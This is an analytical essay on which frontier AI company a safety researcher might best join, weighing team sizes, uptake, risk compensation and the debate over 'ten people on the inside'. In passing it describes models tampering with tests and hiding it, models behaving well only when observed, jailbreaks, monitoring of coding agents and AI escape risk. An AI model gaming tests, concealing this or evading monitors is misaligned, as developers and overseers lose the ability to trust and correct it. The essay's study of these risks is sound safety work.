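# How the Value of AI Safety Work Depends on Which Company One Joins

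## The companies, the jobs and the disagreement

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general AI models or are close to doing so. People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe can apply to any of these companies for a safety role, a job whose main purpose is to make such a catastrophe less likely. They disagree about which company to join, and some think it is best to join none. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a long-standing guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated".

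### The risks, the race and the frameworks

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. It could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a pathogen. It could also come from the AI's own actions, where the main worry is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Misalignment is possible because developers do not write a model's aims directly. They train the model by rewarding some outputs over others, and the reward can fail to match what they wanted. For example, if they reward a coding model whenever its program passes the tests, the model may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, since both earn the same reward. This fault is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could do great damage in one that works for days without supervision and can reach other computers,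 especially if the model has also learned to hide it.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition specifies the AI's effects, but not how it would work internally or how anyone would recognise it when it arrived. Transformative AI matters to the choice of employer because many people in the field expect the greatest danger to come with it, and because the leading companies are all trying to build very powerful general systems.

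Racing means that companies develop AI faster, or with less care, because competitors might get ahead. Companies can end up racing even if none of them wants to, because one that spends two more months testing a model may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that skipped the tests. 80,000 Hours expects this commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike, whatever their leaders believe.

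A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The company picks a threat, such as a model that could guide a person with ordinary scientific training through making a biological weapon. It describes the level of ability at which that threat becomes serious, tests new models for it, and states in advance which protections it will have in place before releasing a model that reaches that level. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies over the following year. Companies draft these policies themselves, largely judge their own compliance, and can rewrite the policies, as several have.

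### The five companies

Model strength is the easiest thing to compare across the five companies. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office-style knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The order at the top changes quickly. When the firm launched the current version on October 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Within a month, newer models had passed both.

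**Anthropic** makes the Claude models. Seven former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its shares began trading in November 2026, and Amazon and Google were among the investors who profited (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). Outside shareholders have little say because the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, according to the prospectus (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), and a separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The company is still losing money, and The Irish Times expected it to burn through billions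 of dollars in its first years on the market (2026, *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*). Its newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, has the top score on the index, at 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has teams for alignment science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and safeguards against misuse.

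**OpenAI**, run by its co-founder Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. It began as a nonprofit. A restructuring in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control of it, and gave Microsoft about a 27% stake. Its GPT-6.2 Astra trails only Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and OpenAI's models are often the cheapest at a given level of ability. OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. Some of its staff work on alignment or test for dangerous capabilities, and in 2024 it said that a board safety committee could delay a release.

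**Google DeepMind** is the AI research arm of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another internal research group, in 2023. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis leads the combined lab. Its employees work for a very large advertising and software business that also owns part of Anthropic. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 in the November ranking by Artificial Analysis, just behind OpenAI's best model. The lab has a Frontier Safety Framework and research teams for alignment and interpretability.

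**Meta** owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, controls most of the votes through a special class of shares. In October 2026, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the models the company calls its most capable, as a step towards "personal superintelligence". Muse Wonder scored 44 on the index, 21 points below the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), although a fuller version of the model came first on one of the nine tests. When 80,000 Hours revised its guide in August 2024, it wrote that Meta, unlike the other three leading companies, had not voiced concern about catastrophic risk, adopted policies against it or set up teams to work on it. Meta published the first version of its safety framework in February 2025.

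**xAI** makes the Grok models. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 and merged it with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. The merged unit became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and in October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI (Reuters, 2026, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*), but most people still call it xAI. The strength of its models is harder to judge than that of the other companies' models. In August, Grok 4.6 tied with OpenAI's best model and trailed only Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis' index (2026, *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*), but that was an older version of the index with different tests. When the new version appeared in October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google the sixth. xAI published a safety framework, the Risk Management Framework, in August 2025.

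A company can announce a safety framework and a named safety team, but outsiders can learn little from either about how many people do the work or what happens to their findings.

### What safety staff do

Two people at the same company with "safety" in their job titles may have almost no day-to-day work in common.

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, and to find out when they do not. Some deliberately build flawed models, such as one that behaves well only when it appears to be under observation, and then check whether their detection methods catch the flaw. Others work on oversight, which means helping people judge work that is too long or too difficult to check unaided, for example by having a second model look for errors and show them to the reviewer. Interpretability researchers study the computation that produces a model's answers, hoping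 to see a hidden aim directly.

Evaluation staff measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. They write tasks that simulate a dangerous activity, such as breaking into a computer network, and give the model the tools an attacker would have. They try hard to get its best performance, because a weaker effort would make the model look safer than it is. Under a safety framework, their results determine which protections the company must put in place.

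Safeguards staff build those protections. They train models to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that screen conversations for signs of misuse, and watch for accounts that repeatedly attempt it.

Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model anywhere and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing a powerful model does good regardless of how responsible the company is, which is not true of most other jobs at the company.

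Safety policy staff write the frameworks and decide who must approve a release. Some also deal with governments. 80,000 Hours points out that this creates a conflict of interest, because the company is helping to write rules for itself and its competitors.

Government institutes, universities and nonprofits also do much of this work, but company staff have better access. They can study unreleased models with computing power that few universities could afford, and talk to the people who will train the next ones.

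Capability work aims to make models able to do more. It includes training larger models on more data, improving their design and refining training methods. According to 80,000 Hours, the overwhelming majority of jobs at a frontier AI company, including those far from any research, speed up this work. A salesperson brings in revenue and a fundraiser brings in capital, and this money pays for the next model. 80,000 Hours advises people against taking such jobs unless they have great trust in the company's leaders.

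Safety and capability work sometimes overlap. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then train the first model to score well on those predictions. Researchers developed the technique largely to make models do what people want, but it also made models far more useful, which attracted customers and investment and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but adds that people in the field argue fiercely about which research does.

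A job title is therefore weak evidence of what the job is for. The main purpose of the work is a better guide, though it can change after hiring. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to apply for other roles instead.

### The disagreement

Suppose a capable researcher has an offer from each of the five companies and cares only about reducing catastrophic risk. She will hear three kinds of advice.

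Some people advise joining the company that cares most about safety. Research changes nothing until someone with authority over a model acts on it, and leaders who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to delay a release or pay for a safeguard when their staff ask. 80,000 Hours leans this way. As a rule of thumb, it considers a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams working on them a much better place to work than one that does neither.

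Others will advise her to join the company that cares least about safety. They argue that the careful company already has plenty of good safety researchers and will fill the post without her. At the careless company, nobody may be doing safety work, so even simple precautions would be an improvement, and a catastrophe that starts there would be no less deadly than one that starts elsewhere.

The third group will tell her to turn down all five. They think any of these jobs would strengthen a company that should not be strengthened, because her research would make its models more useful and her presence would make it look more responsible to customers, regulators and future recruits. The strictest members of this group think nobody should do anything that speeds up AI while there is no plan for making it safe, and many of them want development halted. A milder rule, which 80,000 Hours finds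 reasonable in many cases, is to refuse any job if faster progress towards transformative AI is one of its primary effects. That rule would allow many safety roles but exclude most other jobs at the same companies.

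## What determines the value of one more safety hire

To compare her five offers, the researcher needs the marginal value of each job, the difference one more person makes given everyone already there. This can be small even at a company whose safety team does a lot of good. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected that the post had divided the field's total effect by the number of people in it. The commenter argued that a field of 500 people would have a lot more than half the chance of averting disaster that a field of 1,000 would, so later arrivals add less than the average.

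The value of a job also differs from the value of the company that offers it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a large grantmaker to work on the character of Anthropic's models. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, but he does not treat that as decisive. He knows safety-focused people at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and still thinks they do good by working there.

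### The parts of the calculation

A hire's direct value comes from making her employer's own systems less dangerous. It is the product of four quantities:

*direct value = chance that the company's systems are the decisive ones × risk those systems pose × share of that risk one more person can remove × uptake*

A company's systems are decisive if their behaviour determines whether a catastrophe happens. The first transformative AI is the most likely to be decisive, though a weaker model could be if it caused a catastrophe sooner. The risk is the chance that these systems would cause a catastrophe given the company's current staff and precautions. The share is the fraction of that risk that the new hire's work would remove if the company adopted all of it. Uptake is the fraction of safety staff's findings and proposals that the company acts on.

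Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 30% chance of building the decisive systems and that those systems would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A new hire could remove a thousandth of that risk, and the company acts on half of what she proposes. Her direct value is then a cut of 15 in a million in the chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that cut would save about 120,000 lives in expectation, which is why people in the field take such small numbers seriously. Because the quantities are multiplied, her direct value is zero if any one of them is zero, so even the best safety researcher has no direct value at a company that ignores her.

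The share of the risk one person can remove depends heavily on how many people already work on it. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* models this for the whole field. In its main version, each doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk. The model starts from 350 people and assumes that 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. One more person then lowers the risk by 49 in a million. If 700 people were already there, the same formula would give about 25 in a million.

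If someone else would otherwise have filled the post, the value of a hire is only the difference between what the two candidates would achieve in it. 80,000 Hours considers a job offer some evidence that a person would do the work better than the next candidate, but thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

Some of her safety research may be exportable, meaning that other companies can learn of it and use it. To value exportable research, one calculates the same four-part product for each of those companies and adds up the results. A researcher whose employer has a 5% chance of building the decisive systems can therefore still affect the outcome in the other 95% of cases, provided that her employer lets her publish and the other companies adopt what she finds. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post sceptical of jobs at any of these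 companies, warns that a binding agreement may stop her from sharing important insights outside the company.

She has to subtract from this total any risk her work adds by speeding up the company. According to 80,000 Hours, though, an unusually responsible company might reduce risk by moving faster, if that kept less cautious projects from entering the field. In that case, she would add the reduction in risk to the total instead. This argument works only for someone who thinks such a company exists.

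### Making safety cheaper or the budget larger

Multiplying by uptake doesn't explain why a company accepts one proposal and rejects another. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, offers an explanation in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). In his model, a developer wants its AI to be both safe and useful, but will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. This safety budget can take the form of speed, money or the usefulness of the product. The developer spends it on the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness given up.

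A safety hire can help in two ways. She can find precautions that remove more risk within the company's existing safety budget, or she can persuade the company to enlarge that budget. Suppose a company will tolerate a 5% slowdown and the best available precaution would slow it by 10%. She could find a version that slows it by 4%, or persuade the leaders to accept 10%. At the extreme, a larger budget might mean not training or releasing a model at all.

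Developers use similar language. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses "safety-performance tradeoffs". It recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by adopting them, and measuring the tradeoff on realistic tasks in a setting as close as possible to real use.

The model fits best where a rushed developer shares the safety hire's concerns. Shlegeris imagines a company that agrees with her completely but has a competitor a year behind, and thinks it would be disastrous if the competitor caught up. This company already makes the tradeoffs she would make in its position, so she doesn't need to persuade it to care more. She can help by reducing the time and effort that precautions take, or by giving the company more room to take them. Shlegeris points out that even capability research would let this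 company do more safety work, because a company with a longer lead gains less from each further advance and can spend more of its time on safety. He thinks the effect is weaker in practice, because advances spread to competitors through products, new hires, gossip and hacking.

A reluctant developer places much less weight on the risks a safety hire cares about. The model fits such a company if its staff can bargain. The company needs its skilled employees, and some may leave if it refuses every request, so it accepts changes up to some total cost. Staff will use this budget to request the changes that remove the most risk, so the developer trades efficiently even though it does not share their aims. Working there also makes it easier for them to make sensible requests and check that the company carries them out. Another valuable employee who might quit increases the budget. If the leaders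 share her values and merely think the danger unlikely, she can also increase it by producing evidence that changes their minds.

If she has no such leverage, the company may still adopt safety measures to satisfy somebody else, such as the public, a regulator or employees who have not thought much about the subject. It will choose whatever satisfies them with the least burden on itself, and may pass over a measure that removes a lot of risk for one that is easier to explain. An outside assessor, for example, has to concentrate on points it can justify to its own audience, so the company will concentrate on them too. In this situation there is no general safety budget to enlarge. Shlegeris suggests either steering the pressure towards useful measures or campaigning for particular ones, chosen partly for how easy they are to win.

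A legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would realign the company's incentives with reducing that risk, since the company would have to look for the cheapest real reductions. Shlegeris thinks such a law is implausible because he expects risks of around 10% or 20% a year, and a government that agreed with him would, he thinks, do something much more drastic than set a limit.

He expects both kinds of situation to arise, and considers it plausible that outside pressure will matter more than simple compromise. His essay is an argument about incentives and has no data on how companies have made these decisions. It implies that a researcher who is good at lowering the cost of safety is worth a lot to a company that would use the results, and much less to one that hires safety researchers to win approval.

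Even where the model fits, the company may respond to safety gains by moving faster. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) models this possibility. Risk compensation means behaving more dangerously once something becomes safer, as drivers apparently did when cars improved. In Trammell's model, a company weighs the benefits of more capable AI against the chance that the AI kills everyone. In the simplest version, if the company thinks a world without AI would be as bad as the catastrophe, it responds to extra safety work by building more capable systems until the danger is back where it started. If it thinks a world without AI would be better than the catastrophe, extra safety work raises the danger, because the company deploys systems it would otherwise have judged too risky. Trammell's analogy is that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, there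 would be fewer crashes because nobody would fly.

These results assume that greater capability always brings the company large further benefits. Once the company is close to the most capable system it would want or could afford, it has little reason to use added safety as room for more capability, so most of the safety gain remains. A reader's reply to *Notes on risk compensation* argues that companies can offset safety work only if they are now holding back a lot for safety's sake, and doubts that they are. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work makes them safer without speeding them up. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which draws on a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, reports that competition often increases the offsetting. If offsetting does depend on restraint, as the reader argues, the discount for risk compensation should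 be largest at the most careful company, because it has the most restraint to relax.

### An illustrative comparison

Suppose company A has 200 safety staff, company B has 5, and their systems are equally risky. Leaving out exportable research and added speed for now, suppose also that the next hire can remove a share of the risk proportional to 1/(n+1), where n is the number of safety staff already there. This means, roughly, that each doubling of a team removes the same amount of risk. B can double its team with 5 hires, while A would need 200.

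The next hire at B therefore counts for 1/6 and the next hire at A for 1/201, so the hire at B counts for 33.5 times as much. Including the other quantities reduces this ratio.

| What the comparison includes | Value at B divided by value at A | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Team size only | 33.5 | B |
| Team size, with uptake at B a tenth of that at A | 3.35 | B |
| The same, with a 5% chance that B builds the decisive systems and 30% for A | 0.56 | A |
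| The same, but with a 10% chance for B | 1.12 | B |

The two options break even when B's chance is about 9%. The researcher's choice here depends on whether B's chance is 5% or 10%, and few forecasters could say with confidence which is right for a lagging company.

The result is just as sensitive to how fast returns diminish. If the hire's contribution fell with the square root of n+1, B's lead from team size would be a factor of about 5.8, and its low uptake alone would make A the better choice. The case for joining the neglected company depends on returns falling steeply and on the company using at least some of the hire's work.

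### What the example leaves out

B's systems may be riskier than A's to begin with. A company with five safety staff has probably taken fewer precautions than one with 200, and if it is behind in the race it may be cutting corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in a simulated race were driven towards unsafe development when they fell behind. Participants in a game are a poor stand-in for a company with lawyers and a board, but a company could plausibly react in the same way. In the third row of the table, a hire at B would be as valuable as one at A if B's systems were about 1.8 times as risky. 80,000 Hours adds that an irresponsible company can make carelessness seem normal across the industry, so improving it might also help at other companies.

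The example also treats uptake as fixed, although a hire might raise it. That would make her colleagues' work count for more, so it does the most good where she has many colleagues. Under the 1/(n+1) rule, if the 201st member of A's team raised uptake there by 1% of its present level, she would do about 12 times as much good that way as through her own work. At B, the same proportional rise would do only about a seventh as much good as her own work. But a member of a team of six may find it easier to be heard than a member of a team of 201.

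Counting staff also ignores thresholds. *Against neglectedness* argues that it is the wrong method where work yields little until everything needed is in place. If B needed 20 people to test its models properly, a sixth person might achieve almost nothing unless others followed.

B's safety team may also be small for a good reason. According to *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?*, a shortage of people is a weak sign of opportunity when others share one's values, know the facts and act sensibly. Other safety researchers may have looked at B and concluded that its leaders would not listen. But they may also have stayed away because A is a nicer place to work. *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* suggests that there is a bias of this kind in Anthropic's favour. If so, the unfilled posts elsewhere would be a real opportunity.

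Finally, the comparison between the two companies assumes an average hire, and the researcher is not average. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* also models a case in which a tenth of the people in the field have 90% of the impact. In that case, the median professional removes 31 in a million of the risk, while the mean is 286. Those figures depend on the assumed inequality between researchers, but if that assumption is even roughly right, her fit for a particular job could matter more than most differences between employers. Carlsmith cited his own suitability for the work as one reason for joining Anthropic.

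### Why the numbers are guesses

Nobody has measured these quantities well. The catastrophe has not happened, so no one can calculate from past cases how much a safety team reduces its likelihood. Outsiders rarely see the proposals a company turned down. And no one can compare how the same company would do with and without the extra researcher.

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, estimated that a new safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives about $5 million a year to highly effective global health charities. The estimate assumed that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk, and that a newcomer keeps 30% of the credit after allowing for replaceability. Hazem, a first-year university student, admitted that nobody had measured the first number and that the second was a judgement call. The calculation also put the chance of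 an AI catastrophe at 0.75%, based on a forecasting group's estimate. The following month, a member of that group pointed out that its estimate was actually 25%. The two figures differ by a factor of 33, which is about as large as B's whole advantage from team size.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low estimate of 830 years of life saved per researcher and a middle estimate of 5 million. Both are averages over the whole field, so they don't measure what one more researcher would add.

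Comparing companies avoids some of this uncertainty. If the same estimate of AI's general danger applies to both A and B, an error in it changes the value of both jobs by the same proportion and does not affect which ranks higher. Errors about uptake or about which company will build the decisive systems can change the ranking.

It is uncertain whether safety work helps at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, replied to Hazem that the hard part was making the effect positive. He thinks even worthless research does harm because it takes up attention, and that exaggerated results encourage false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell. He would advise against starting a safety career without a theory of why that happened and how to avoid repeating it. If they are right about a particular line of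 work, the worst place to do it would be a company that readily adopts its staff's ideas.

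## Large safety teams and small ones

The hypothetical companies with 200 and 5 safety staff resemble real ones. OpenAI has about 200 people working on safety, and xAI had two or three for most of 2025. But these figures come from different people who counted different kinds of work, and the gap is much smaller when one counts the same kind of work at both companies.

### Counting the staff

The OpenAI figure comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified about the company's safety groups, as reported in The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). He included the teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, apply the Preparedness Framework, do alignment research, carry out investigations and write the model spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Palazzolo's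 *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated in July 2026, puts the workforce at roughly 4,500, so about 4.4% of staff work on safety by this broad definition.

A narrower definition of safety work gives a far smaller number. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can do. By August 2024, only about 16 remained. Kolter's count is more than 12 times that remaining group. Hiring since 2024 may explain part of the difference, but Kolter also included people who build guardrails for current products, and Kokotajlo would probably have left many of them out.

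OpenAI has since made its safety staff harder to count. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the company broke up its preparedness team and moved the work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. There is a case for this, since a central team's warnings can be ignored, while an analyst who sits with the engineers is closer to the decisions. But that analyst may also spend half her week on other work, which a headcount would not show.

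Two people told The Washington Post that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin describe the team's job as preventing major harms, such as someone using the chatbot to build cyberweapons. They compare it with "dozens" of people on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. xAI began recruiting more safety staff after a scandal in January 2026 over sexualised images that Grok had made of real people. One of the advertised jobs was to build software that detects abuse, spam and threats to child safety, so a larger safety team at xAI may not mean many more people working on catastrophic risk.

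Only one count covers several companies at once. It comes from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, in which she called her figures a rough estimate. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat adds that she did not disclose her method or define a safety role.

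| Company | Safety staff | Period | Who counted | Whom they included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 | 2026 | Kolter, via The Verge | Guardrails, evaluations, preparedness, alignment, model spec, investigations |
| OpenAI | About 16, down from 30 | August 2024 | Kokotajlo, via Fortune | People working on AGI safety |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | Most of 2025 | Two people, via Siddiqui and colleagues | The team for preventing major harms |
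| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together | About 373 | March 2026 | Olson, via Mentat | Full-time safety staff, not defined |

Subtracting OpenAI's 200 and xAI's three from Olson's total leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. That figure is too low if Olson defined safety work more narrowly than Kolter did and so counted fewer than 200 people at OpenAI. Her total excludes Meta.

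The case for joining a small team depends on who is counted as part of each team. Under the rule that the next hire on a team of n people counts for 1/(n+1), a hire who joins three people at xAI counts for about 50 times as much as one who joins 200 at OpenAI. If the three do the same job as a team of 40 at OpenAI, and only that team is counted, the factor is about 10. A researcher with several offers should therefore ask each company how many people do the work she would do, and how many of them do it full time.

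Safety teams have probably grown while shrinking as a share of their companies. *Have we already lost?*, an essay looking for reasons for optimism about AI risk, notes that many safety teams at frontier developers have expanded since 2024. Other departments have been hiring too. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related work rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Safety's share of published research has also fallen steadily at Anthropic, according to *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, though its author says the product side of the company may simply have started publishing more. The number of safety staff matters more than their share for the marginal value of a new hire's own research. Their share may affect whether the company uses that research, because a safety team has more people to persuade as the rest of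 the company grows.

### What ten people could do

The best-known argument for joining a company with a small safety team is Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025). It describes a hypothetical company that occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. The company is rushing and is bad at putting safety measures in place. Ten of its employees are very worried. Shlegeris considers it "scarily plausible" that such a company will build dangerously capable AI, either as the clear leader or as one of several companies at about the same level.

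The ten have some freedom, because in many startups whoever does a piece of work decides how to do it. But they have almost no political capital. Shlegeris thinks they can at most make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. This limits what they can do in two ways.

Their measures have to use little computing power, since nobody will give the team much. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's total. The measures must also require very little from anyone else, because the company will drop a precaution that makes other people's work harder. Suppose the ten want to stop the company's own coding agents from doing damage. If they require engineers to get approval before an agent touches an important server, the engineers will complain and the company will drop the rule. If they write a program that reads the agents' logs overnight and flags suspicious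 actions, they can make it as complicated as they like, because nobody else has to use it.

This is one reason Shlegeris favours AI control, his organisation's speciality, which means designing safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get round them. A single team can often handle most of the complexity of such safeguards. Besides building them, the ten could gather concrete evidence of danger to show their leaders. They could also do alignment research to try to produce a model that people could more safely trust with later decisions.

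Shlegeris says a cautious developer would want less than a 1% chance of its AIs escaping in their first year of deployment, and he does not expect the ten people to bring the company's risk near that level. He thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially if they were very thoughtful, and he would like every major developer to have at least a few such people.

He also thinks they would need help from outside the company, where many more people would be worried about catastrophe. If the careless company is well ahead, he suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research that the leader can adopt over making their own systems safer. If several companies are equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on stopping their own employer from causing a disaster and leave research that any company could use to people elsewhere. In that case, the careless company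 would be a poor place for a researcher who wants to publish.

In the comments, Shlegeris exempted Anthropic from the argument. He wrote that many people there will already try to put reasonable safety techniques into practice, so one more person adds much less to that effort. He thought Anthropic might still be a good choice for someone doing exportable research. When people are thinking of quitting a company with very few safety staff, he usually advises them to stay, though it depends on their skills.

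### Whether the ten would get anywhere

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's workflow unchanged, since even asking colleagues for information takes up their time. He thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating how complicated a large company's systems are and how many constraints their builders face. Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly be working on AI the company uses internally. Shah did accept one example, saying the team could probably monitor internal AI use after the fact, especially if the same analysis gave the company information it wanted.

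If that concession is right, the ten can still do something useful, but less than Shlegeris had in mind. It is also a reason to look for safety measures that benefit the product. Another commenter proposed safeguards that catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. A company might want these for commercial reasons, and then the ten would not need to use their influence to get them adopted.

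The commenters also disagreed about how much of the company's computing power a safety team would get. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to use 3% reasoned that ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would get 1% on headcount alone, and could get more because some of their requests would be obviously sensible, such as monitoring how staff use the company's models. Shah also started at 1% but guessed 0.3%, arguing that safety work usually needs less computing power than training larger models and that the company would value it less. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised, and then failed to give, its superalignment team, which was set up to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. The tenfold difference between the estimates matters less than it seems to, because Shah thinks a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

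On a small team, it matters more who the members are. Shah thought ten AGI safety researchers picked at random would probably not accomplish much, although a very well-chosen group might. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which he considers unusual among safety researchers. A strong researcher who dislikes office politics therefore has reason to be wary of the claim that she would do the most good on a small team.

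The company could also shut the ten out. One commenter suggested that it might stop teams from sharing information, stop hiring people worried about misalignment because it sees them as troublemakers, or move its most dangerous work into a small secret project. Shah replied that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, even if no one blocks it on purpose. Another commenter warned that an irresponsible company might prevent the ten from publishing evidence of danger, or even from gathering it, but acknowledged that the company might distrust evidence from outside, which would be a reason to have people inside.

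Some readers thought past resignations might show that safety staff could achieve little, since those who quit knew more about their prospects than any outsider. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employers were too incautious. He said most of them had found the work very unpleasant and believed their research would go better elsewhere. Their work could still have been useful, but their reasons for leaving suggest that a team of ten at a careless company might soon shrink.

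Nobody in the discussion could point to a team like this that had succeeded or failed. xAI in 2025 comes closest in size, with a third as many people as the scenario requires. The argument rests on the participants' sense of how companies work. Shah, who was describing life inside a large developer, was one of the more pessimistic participants.

Shlegeris has since become less keen on the idea. In his 2026 essay for Redwood Research, he still thinks it reasonably likely that a few people using techniques that companies can adopt with little sacrifice will be an important source of safety. But he now puts more weight on pushing companies to give up more for safety. He worries that looking at the problem from the companies' side led him to think too much about what people with weak influence can do, and too little about how to bring about major changes. Ten people who can barely avoid being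 fired are in a poor position to demand such changes, so his change of emphasis somewhat weakens the case for joining them.

### Whether Anthropic has too many

A less extreme proposal is to move people between two companies that both have serious safety teams. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, argued in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that more safety researchers should consider working at Google DeepMind. He thought Google might build the most capable models, because it has a lot of talent and owns its computers. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, and a supplier such as Amazon could compete with it and stop supplying it.

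Xu suspected that people were biased towards joining Anthropic, partly because it is a nicer place to work and partly because of its location. Anthropic was the obvious choice for people who wanted to live in the San Francisco Bay Area until Google DeepMind started a safety team there. Xu had heard that many people joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence of this. Two members of Google DeepMind's alignment team replied encouraging people to apply, which shows that the team wanted more people but not that Anthropic had too many.

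Xu's evidence is thin, and part of it is out of date, since Anthropic's best public model now scores higher than Google's on the Artificial Analysis index. It is still reasonable to suspect a bias, because a pleasant workplace attracts people whether or not it needs them. Xu thought the choice between these two companies mattered less than the choice of whether to work at a frontier company at all.

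The main counter-argument is that putting many strong safety researchers in one place may bring compounding returns, because they can work together, learn from one another and get good feedback. A commenter who made this argument in reply to Xu also guessed, without being sure, that Anthropic gives each safety researcher more computing power than Google DeepMind does. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* lends this guess some support, since safety researchers at Google DeepMind have told its author that they struggle to get resources or permission to publish.

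A safety team can have both compounding and diminishing returns. To illustrate the compounding with invented numbers, suppose each colleague makes everyone else on a team 0.5% more productive. A hire who joins a team of 200 produces twice what she would alone, because 200 colleagues each add 0.5%. She also adds 0.5% to the output of each of them, which comes to one more person's work, so the team gains three people's worth of work in total. If she joined a team of five, the team would gain only 1.05 people's worth.

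But the larger team was already producing far more, so her contribution is about 0.75% of its new total, compared with about 17% at the small team. If each doubling of safety work removes the same amount of risk, and uptake and the riskiness of the systems are equal, she still does about 23 times as much good at the small team. Strong colleagues at the larger team narrow the gap, since the factor would be 33.5 without compounding.

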